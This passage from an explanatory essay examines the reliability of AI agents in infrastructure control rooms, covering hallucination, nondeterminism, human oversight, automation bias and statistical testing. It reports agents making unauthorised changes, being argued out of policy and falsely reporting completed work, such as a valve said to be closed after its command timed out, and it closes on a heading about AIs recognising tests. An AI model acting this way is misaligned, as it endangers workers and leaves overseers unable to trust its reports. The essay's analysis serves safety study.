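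Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how fast people respond. In the blackout example, operators have a few minutes to reverse the AI's mistake. After the next line trips, closing the original breaker no longer solves the problem.

One response is to have the AI prefer actions that operators can reverse. Stewart and colleagues argue that a temporary power cut is better than a wildfire or a death, and that AI systems should follow the same principle. California utilities already shut off lines in dangerous winds. In Utah, operators had to cut power to more than 800 homes to protect a woman who had climbed onto a transformer.

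This principle is sensible but hard to turn into a rule. Even a temporary power cut could kill someone who depends on an electric ventilator at home. An agent that cut power at every sign of danger would also cause many unnecessary outages.

Newer models break fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company generally did best in the Princeton tests. The rules included making no unauthorised changes, checking customers' identities and not letting customers talk the agent out of company policy. But the tests involved airline bookings, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would treat a locked valve or a disabled alarm.

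### False statements and false reports

LLMs sometimes produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part statistical explanation.

The first part concerns the early stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, compare writing true statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that, roughly,

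error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

The judging errors are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The pressure limit of a particular pump is a similar kind of fact, and it may not appear in the training text at all.

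A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On average, the model that guesses gets 860 points and gives 140 false answers, yet it ranks above the model that admits uncertainty, which gets 800 points.

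If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would drop to 720 and rank lower. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main tests are scored, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the overall incentive to guess in place. In a control room, the penalty should be much larger. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

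Some tests already penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The results from Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs it, have improved a lot:

| Model | Right answers | Net score | Wrong answers (implied) | Share of questions it couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer |
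|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops the questions that had become too easy. The comparison therefore probably understates the progress, though the two models come from different companies. Claude Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer more than half the time when it didn't have the right one.

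Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon do much better on that last measure, at 4%. A low figure isn't enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines most questions, has the third-lowest figure, at 8%.

A false report about completed work can be more dangerous than a wrong fact. Suppose an agent sends a command to close a valve and the command times out, but the agent still reports that the valve is closed. A maintenance worker then opens the pipe behind it. Stewart and colleagues note that people still check many such steps by hand, including lockout, in which workers physically lock equipment in the off position. A company could be tempted to skip that check if its agent is usually right.

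Other false statements mostly waste money. If an AI gives the wrong location for a fault on an underground cable, the crew digs in the wrong place and soon discovers the error.

The Princeton results are more relevant than tests of factual knowledge, which don't measure whether agents report their own work correctly. The results are also less encouraging, because most of the agents were poor at telling which of their tasks had succeeded. An agent with that weakness can falsely report success without intending to deceive.

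### Answers that arrive too late

A correct command can do harm if it comes too late. Stewart and colleagues give the example of an AI-controlled battery that should respond within one second but gets its data after five. If the grid's frequency dips for three seconds and recovers, the battery will start discharging after the dip is over and push the frequency too high. Other controllers may then react, and the frequency can swing back and forth.

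The model's computing time is only part of the delay. A reading also has to travel from the sensor to the model, and the command has to travel from the model to the equipment. Some grid sensors report 30 times a second, while ordinary supervisory readings may arrive every four seconds and weather data every five minutes. A faster model won't help much if the reading it needs is already four seconds old.

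Average delay can be as misleading as average accuracy. Stewart and colleagues recommend measuring the worst-case delay under heavy computing load, which an emergency is likely to cause. Alarms arrive in bursts, the AI has more text to read, and other users of the same cloud service may be sending extra requests.

Utilities can shorten the delay by running the AI on a computer in the substation, which also keeps it working if communications fail. But such computers have limited processing power, so the models have to be smaller. A utility may have to choose between the most capable model and one that responds in time for fast control loops, though a delay of several minutes hardly matters for planning work.

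Late answers rank low here because they are easy to detect. The controller can check the time on each command and reject any that have expired. Some other control then has to take over, but the controller can at least detect when that is necessary.

### Different actions on identical inputs

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In practice, the same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the output should therefore be the same every time.

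*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

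The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

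The order of the additions changes because a server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into parts. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is more likely, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

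Researchers have disagreed about the cause. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed the changing order partly to the timing of parallel calculations inside the chip. Horace He repeated one such calculation 1,000 times and got identical results, and he argues that the changing batches are the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, also treats the timing explanation as incomplete.

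Yuan and colleagues measured how much the variation matters by running four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The models always picked the most likely token. On a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or fewer than three problems. On a 500-problem test, the same model varied by about one point. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation.

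He solved this by rewriting the software so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test, an early version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running LLMs, adopted the method. An operator that runs its own model can remove this cause of variation if it can accept the slower speed. Customers of a cloud service depend on the provider to do it. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so part of the inconsistency in the Princeton results may come from deliberate randomness.

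An agent at a substation might respond to the same alarms by opening a breaker one day and leaving it closed the next. At least one of those choices is probably wrong, and the harm comes from the wrong choice, whether or not the agent would repeat it. The inconsistency also makes tests less informative and may prevent engineers from reproducing an accident when they investigate it.

Repeatable software wouldn't make the agent reliable, either. Sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, and a chlorine level of 0.81 instead of 0.80 is a new input that could change the same close decision. If the model is wrong, repeatable software will also give the same wrong answer at every site with the same readings. Random variation makes it slightly less likely that all the sites fail together.

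### The failures compared

| Failure | Visible when it happens? | Reversible? | Do measurements show improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sites fail together | Yes, but the shared cause may take time to find | Slowly, since each site may need restarting | No direct measurements |
| Manipulation by attackers | Often not, especially if it is gradual | Depends on the action; staff must also check the model and its data | Unknown; the Princeton study left attacks out |
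| Rare conditions and drift | Rare-condition errors sometimes, drift seldom | Retraining can correct the model but not damaged equipment | Unknown; high robustness scores come from much easier changes |
| Irreversible or unauthorised actions | Usually, unless the agent also disables an alarm | Only some unauthorised actions, and often only for a short time | Yes, newer models break fewer rules in airline tasks |
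| False statements and reports | Only if someone checks | Yes, if someone finds out before acting on them | Yes for factual questions, mixed for judging their own success |
| Late answers | Yes, if commands carry a time | Usually, if another control takes over quickly | Not in the Princeton scores; depends largely on where the model runs |
| Different actions on identical inputs | Only if someone repeats the input | Depends on the action | Little in agents' results, though software can remove one cause |

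## Can human operators catch the AI's errors?

Human operators, the usual safeguard against unreliable AI, catch many errors, and good AI support can make them faster and more accurate. But they are much worse at catching a plausible error from a system that is usually right. In simulator experiments by a Berlin research group, between 25% and 95% of participants rejected an automated aid's wrong diagnosis, depending partly on whether they had seen the aid fail before. Even if operators caught 95% of errors, dozens a year would still get through at the water works.

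### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on human supervision. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make the operators' job harder:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. Operators keep the rest, which mostly means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After years of watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner.
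3. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm has no time for that.
4. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less.
5. People can't watch for rare faults for long. Even highly motivated people lose effective visual attention after about half an hour if little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.
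6. The company installed the automation because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, who therefore can't check each decision in real time. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

At the water works, operators who used to set the chlorine dose by hand could probably tell when an AI's set point looked odd, but their successors may never have set one. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring newly automated plants. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

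The last step of the argument is too strong for some jobs. An operator who can't reproduce an AI's calculation can still see whether the chlorine level is steady, and Bainbridge accepts that people can judge whether a decision is broadly acceptable. The half-hour limit applies to passive watching, not to approving 200 decisions a day. But if each approval takes as long as making the decision, say a minute, checking all 200 takes over three hours a day and the AI saves little work.

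### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation didn't report it, and commission errors, in which the operator follows wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis, but that how strong it is varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

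Operators can also lose skill over time, becoming worse at doing the job without the automation. CISA warns utilities that an operator may miss safety information because the AI missed it, and may also forget how to run the equipment by hand.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, put 56 engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis, and a fourth group worked without one. The researchers warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis against the instruments.

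While the aid was right, students who had it diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, against 91% in the manual group, and found them faster. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid made an error, and 18 of the 42 students who had it (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Skipped checks explain only some of these errors. Eleven of the 18 students who made the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but the 18 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. It made no significant difference whether the aid only gave a diagnosis, also recommended actions, or carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Limiting an AI to advice may therefore not make people check it better, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

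The students were still better off with the aid. Over all 19 faults, a student working manually would have made about 1.7 wrong diagnoses on average, and a student with the aid about 0.4. Nearly all the errors students made with the aid occurred when the aid was wrong. The aid is worth using if a wrong diagnosis only causes a delay, but not if the aid's errors are the dangerous ones.

People who have seen the aid fail are much less likely to accept its errors. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested 88 students on a similar task. Nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail accepted a wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had already seen one failure (5%).

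Experience with one kind of failure may not help operators catch another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training. Those participants later made fewer omission errors, but not fewer commission errors. A utility would probably have to show its operators each important way its AI can fail.

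Experienced professionals make these mistakes too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots responded to ice on their aircraft. Automated advice improved the pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists didn't ignore the suggestions even though they were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases.

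### Experiments with AI support

A study using a simulated formaldehyde plant gives more direct evidence about AI in a control room. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first group had an ordinary alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI that detected faults early and listed the steps to fix them.

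In two fairly simple scenarios, where the pressure in a tank was falling, the AI group brought the plant back to normal faster than the group with on-screen procedures and had fewer alarms. The AI gave almost no measurable benefit in the third scenario, where participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. Filtering the alarms helped in that scenario. Significantly fewer people with filtered alarms than with unfiltered ones let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm. For emergencies, a utility might gain more from a better alarm system than from an AI adviser.

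Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed 47 participants in the same simulator, probably including many of the same people. Those with AI support acted faster and reported a lower workload, but they scored lower on situational awareness and the plant recovered no better. The abstract says awareness increased, but the paper's detailed results show the opposite. The study treated the AI's suggestions as the best possible actions, so its results concern the value of good advice and don't show whether people can spot bad advice.

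In an experiment with a decision-support system for nuclear plants, 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time with the system than without it.

There is much less evidence from power grids. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an AI that suggests how to prevent overloads if a piece of equipment fails, but they had only one participant.

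### People checking LLM output

LLMs may be harder to check than older decision aids because their output is longer and usually reads well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a test fail, and sometimes had one that the available tests didn't detect.

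Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail, but they often missed silent ones and remained confident that the code was right. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. An operator at the water works could make the same mistake by checking that the AI's new set point is within the normal range, but not whether it suits the dirty river water coming in. Requiring someone to approve every command wouldn't prevent this.

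Some of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI's work less over time. One examined the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was "doing a good job". Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Researching a question online doesn't always help people catch an AI's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and asked them to judge its answers. After researching the questions online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

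People using an AI can also do worse than the AI would alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use an LLM scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so having access to it gave physicians little of its advantage.

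Results from many other experiments fit this pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction. The combination typically beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person typically lowered performance when the AI was better.

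Whether an AI's errors are caught also depends on who is checking. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that LLM suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. The people who gain most from an AI's advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### How many errors get through?

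At a 99% success rate, the water works' agent gets 730 of its 73,000 yearly decisions wrong. An operator who catches 90% of these errors, in line with HSE's typical assumption, misses 73. If 1% of errors are dangerous and the operator catches those as often as the rest, a dangerous error gets through about every 16 months, which is too often even for SIL 1.

The operator will also reject some correct decisions. Rejecting just 1% of them would mean 723 needless rejections a year, more than the 657 errors caught. If the operator replaced those correct decisions with wrong ones, supervision would cause more errors than it prevented. It could still be worthwhile if the errors caught included a few disasters and the needless rejections only wasted some chlorine.

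Operators may also supervise a better AI less carefully. The last column of the table illustrates this effect with invented catch rates.

| AI's error rate | Errors a year | Get through if the operator always catches 90% | Get through if the catch rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 730 | 73 | 73 (90% caught) |
| 0.1% | 73 | 7.3 | 22 (70% caught) |
| 0.01% | 7.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 (50% caught) |

In the last column, the AI becomes 100 times better but the water works gets only 20 times fewer errors, which is still a large improvement. Even if the operator stopped checking, an AI with a 0.1% error rate would let through only 73 errors, the same number as the original AI with a careful operator. Complacency is therefore a weak argument against using a better AI, but it does mean that multiplying the AI's error rate by a fixed human error rate gives an unreliable estimate.

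We don't know whether catch rates fall like this. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. But those sessions lasted a couple of hours at most, and an operator might go years without seeing an error. If four operators share the work equally and the AI makes one error in 100,000 decisions, each would encounter an error about once every five and a half years. When that first error came, most would never have seen the AI fail, and in the experiments people without that experience were about four times as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

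### False alarms

Operators would have less to check if the AI flagged its doubtful decisions and they reviewed only those. Suppose it flags 90% of its wrong decisions and 10% of its correct ones. With 200 decisions a day and a 1% error rate, the operator gets about 22 flags a day, and one in 12 is a real error. With a 0.01% error rate, the operator still gets about 20 flags a day, but only one in about 1,100 is a real error. The operator would then see about eight weeks of false alarms for each real error, and could reasonably conclude that the flags are worthless.

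The AI could raise fewer flags as it improved, but it would have to be very good at telling its right decisions from its wrong ones. Most agents in the Princeton tests were poor at this. This ability also affects how many staff a utility needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%. At the water works, that would be 78 or 59 reviews a day, for a target far below what a utility would accept.

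False alarms can cause accidents as well as extra work. CISA warns that they distract operators and may lead to further human error. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

### What makes supervision work

Operators need time to understand a problem as well as to act on it. At the water works, the storage tank provides that time. If a process can stop safely, an automatic shutdown can provide it too.

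Operators also need information that doesn't come from the AI. If the AI and the operator both rely on a chlorine sensor that reads half the true level, the operator can't notice the error. A second sensor or a hand test of the water would reveal it. Bainbridge suggested wiring the most important displays directly to the instruments, so the displays keep working if the computer fails.

Independent readings aren't enough if people look at them only after seeing the AI's answer. In the 2012 experiment, most of the students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had the right readings in front of them, and nearly everyone who worked without the aid diagnosed the fault correctly. When there is time, a utility could ask operators to make their own diagnosis before comparing it with the AI's. This would slow decisions down, so it makes most sense for the few that could do serious harm.

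Faults should also be easy to see. Bainbridge points out that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a dosing pump slowly clogs, the controller runs it faster and the chlorine level stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. A display of the pump's speed would reveal the fault much earlier.

Regular practice helps operators keep their manual skills. Bainbridge recommends a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training if that isn't practical. Some operators may welcome the chance to take control. At one automated plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual whenever managers were away.

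It is hard to measure how fast manual skill fades in short experiments. In the life-support simulator, students whose aid had carried out the repairs for two hours controlled the system slightly worse afterwards, while the other students with an aid improved. The effect was weak, and the experiment was too short to show what would happen after five years.

A simulator can also show operators what the AI's failures look like. Bainbridge warns against adding artificial failures to a live system to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reichenbach and colleagues' results suggest that planting a few errors in training could provide much of the same benefit without causing that distrust.

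None of these measures helps when the operator has only seconds to act. The last line in the blackout example trips within seconds, and some grid batteries must respond within one second. Bainbridge says that when failures happen this fast, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they shouldn't build the process.

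## How much testing would show that an AI is reliable enough?

To show that a controller fails dangerously less than once in ten years, engineers would need about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure. In general, the failure-free period must be roughly three times as long as the time between failures that they want to demonstrate. This is feasible for modest targets, especially if many sites share the testing, but demonstrating that a system meets the strictest safety limits would take hundreds of thousands of years. Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough to show that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but not far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths.

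### The rule of three

If an AI has the same probability p of a dangerous failure on every trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the clean run must be so long that an AI with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

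The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on driverless cars, uses the same formula. The requirement rises to 4.6/p at 99% confidence and falls to 0.7/p at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

The table applies the rule to the water works' agent, which makes 200 decisions a day.

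| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free test needed | Time at one water works |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 decisions | 300 decisions | 1.5 days |
| One in 10,000 decisions | 30,000 decisions | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁵ an hour (loosest limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ an hour (loosest limit of SIL 3) | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ an hour (the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures) | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

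Thirty-four similar water works could gather 34 years of experience in one year, so a large vendor could demonstrate SIL 1 failure rates. Protective devices that act only on demand are even easier to test, because testers can create the demands. If a trip stops the pump correctly in all of 3,000 realistic tests, the tests show that its failure probability is below one in 1,000.

An AI whose failure rate is exactly at the limit still passes the test one time in 20. If a vendor tested 20 such AIs and published only the clean run, that result would not be evidence that the AI is reliable. Good systems also often fail the test. An AI with a third of the permitted failure rate has only a 37% chance of finishing without a failure, and even one with a tenth of that rate fails the test about a quarter of the time.

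### When the test finds a failure

One failure doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. Testers now need an AI with failure rate p to have at most a 5% chance of producing zero or one failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 4.7/p.

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If it fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Two failures raise the total to about 6.3/p, where p is the failure rate they want to rule out, or 63,000 trials in this case.

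Before they start, testers should decide how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If they plan for 30,000 trials and extend the test to 47,000 only when a failure turns up, an AI whose failure rate is exactly at the acceptable limit gets a second chance to pass. This raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

These figures also assume that nobody repairs the AI after the failure. Engineers will want to repair it, but the repaired AI is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do. Only a long run without failures after the fix can show that it worked.

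Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because common faults tend to appear first. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In another group of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

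### Why testing can't reach the strictest limits

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the best-known case that testing cannot show that a system meets such limits. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 were. They then look for ways to avoid such long tests.

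One way to estimate reliability is to remove bugs, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the line continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear, so nobody could check whether the line continued that far.

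Another approach is to run several separately written versions and use the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence needs testing too. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, any given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, joint failures would be 1,000 times more frequent than assumed, yet 100 years of testing would most likely show none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. AI models trained on much the same text could easily share mistakes too.

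Testing faster than real time can help with slow systems, but not with a flight controller that takes ten readings a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the same aviation target. They set this case aside because their subject was fast real-time control.

For AI in infrastructure, the most important kind of testing may be simulation. Showing that the water works' agent meets the loosest SIL 1 limit takes about 2.5 million decisions, as many as it makes in 34 years. If each takes ten seconds of computing, 100 copies of the agent could make them all in three days, so the number of trials is not an obstacle. The remaining problems are whether the simulated decisions resemble real ones and whether anyone can mark 2.5 million answers correctly.

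Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point two decades after their first paper, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accept that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that doubts about the test software, and about the program that marks the answers, limit what can be concluded from them. If the marking program misses one kind of dangerous dose, it will miss it every time it appears.

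They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate. Some nuclear protection systems could be a few lines of code, while air traffic control is a huge distributed system, so applying one limit to both would be absurd. Still, some requirements have become harder to demonstrate. The protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail at most once in ten million demands, and the one proposed for the UK's later EPR design at most once in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating the second target would take three billion test demands without a failure.

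According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods combine that prior belief with the test results. In the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

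R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior belief. For someone who starts with no knowledge at all, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, such a person should expect an even chance of another 1,000.

Prior knowledge can support a much higher estimate of reliability, but little of that estimate then comes from the test. If a is 1, the median time to the next failure is b hours before the test and b + t₀ hours after it. To claim a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, engineers would need to have believed before the test that it was 999,000 hours.

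Testing helps a lot in ruling out frequent failures. Say the water works' engineers think there is a 10% chance that their agent has a hidden flaw. If the flaw would cause a dangerous failure in one decision in 1,000, then 5,000 decisions (25 days) without such a failure would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to less than 0.1%. If it would cause one in a million decisions to fail, the same test would leave the chance at almost 10%, so any confidence that the agent lacks this rarer flaw must come from something other than the test.

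A developer's track record can be evidence that its next system will be reliable, but it is usually weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that after n successes in a row, if nothing else is known, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes the chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system misses its target. The estimate also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

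Mathematical proof can justify much more confidence in a small program than testing can, though a proof covers a description of the system and not the physical plant. Formal verification is also tractable only if engineers design the system for it, according to Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation*, and nobody designs LLMs that way.

Good development practice gives a third kind of support. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that it is mainly evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than evidence that it fails at a particular low rate. This is plausible for a simple trip but hardly applies to an LLM already known to make mistakes. The case for an LLM would therefore have to depend much more on its record in the same job.

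### Does the test resemble the job?

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that even with ordinary software, the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If an AI doses clean groundwater perfectly for ten years, that is little evidence that it would be reliable at a treatment works that draws from a muddy river.

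Rare events are the hardest to include in a trial. If a dangerous surge of dirty water comes once every five years on average, a three-year trial has a 55% chance of not including one. Running the trial at many sites helps, but 1,000 sites could add up to a lot of operating time in one mild month without a single flood or heatwave.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by testing emergencies separately. If the agent handles 300 varied, realistic surges without a dangerous mistake, it probably fails in fewer than one surge in 100. If a surge happens once every five years, the agent would then fail dangerously during a surge less than once in 500 years. Observing 300 real surges would take 1,500 years. However, the calculation depends on knowing which emergencies can happen and how often, and it leaves out any that nobody listed.

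The trials must also be independent. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but if the agent always responds to a given scenario in the same way, only 300 of them can be independent. If its responses vary, repeating a scenario provides more information, but only about that scenario. Slightly changed scenarios, such as one with a chlorine reading of 0.81 instead of 0.80, add less evidence than the same number of distinct scenarios, because the agent may fail on all of them for the same reason.

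### How much evidence survives an update?

Strictly, none of the testing done before a change counts afterward, because the formula assumes an unchanged system. This would severely limit what testing could show about a controller that retrains every night, like the heating system described earlier. At one decision every five minutes, each version makes 288 decisions before the next replaces it, enough to show only that it fails less than about once in 100 decisions.

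Discarding all earlier results is too strict for most updates, but even a small chance of a bad update can outweigh years of good results. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update introduces a flaw causing one dangerous failure a month. Averaged over many such updates, that is one dangerous failure every eight years, which exceeds the SIL 1 limit of one every 11 years. Three months without a dangerous failure would rule out such a flaw with 95% confidence. A flaw that caused one dangerous failure every ten years would take 30 years without one to rule out, so for rare flaws the utility would again depend on its prior belief that the update was harmless.

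How much of the earlier test evidence still applies also depends on what changed. In conventional engineering, designers can replace one weak part, test it thoroughly and keep most of their confidence in the rest. A utility can do the same if it only tightens a limit outside its AI. But retraining a neural network may change all of its internal numbers at once, and then the old evidence doesn't clearly apply to any part of it.

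A practical compromise is to replay old decisions through both the old and new versions of the agent. If the two disagree on 0.5% of a year's 73,000 decisions, engineers have 365 differences to review. Where they agree, the old evidence about those inputs still counts. But the replay covers only conditions that have already occurred. The utility also has to know that an update happened, because a cloud provider that changes its model without notice would invalidate the tests.

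*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, concedes that the assumption that the system has not changed is normally wrong, but argues for doing the calculation anyway. If a record is too short to support a claim even when all the evidence is counted, the claim is clearly overoptimistic.

### What if the AI recognises the test?

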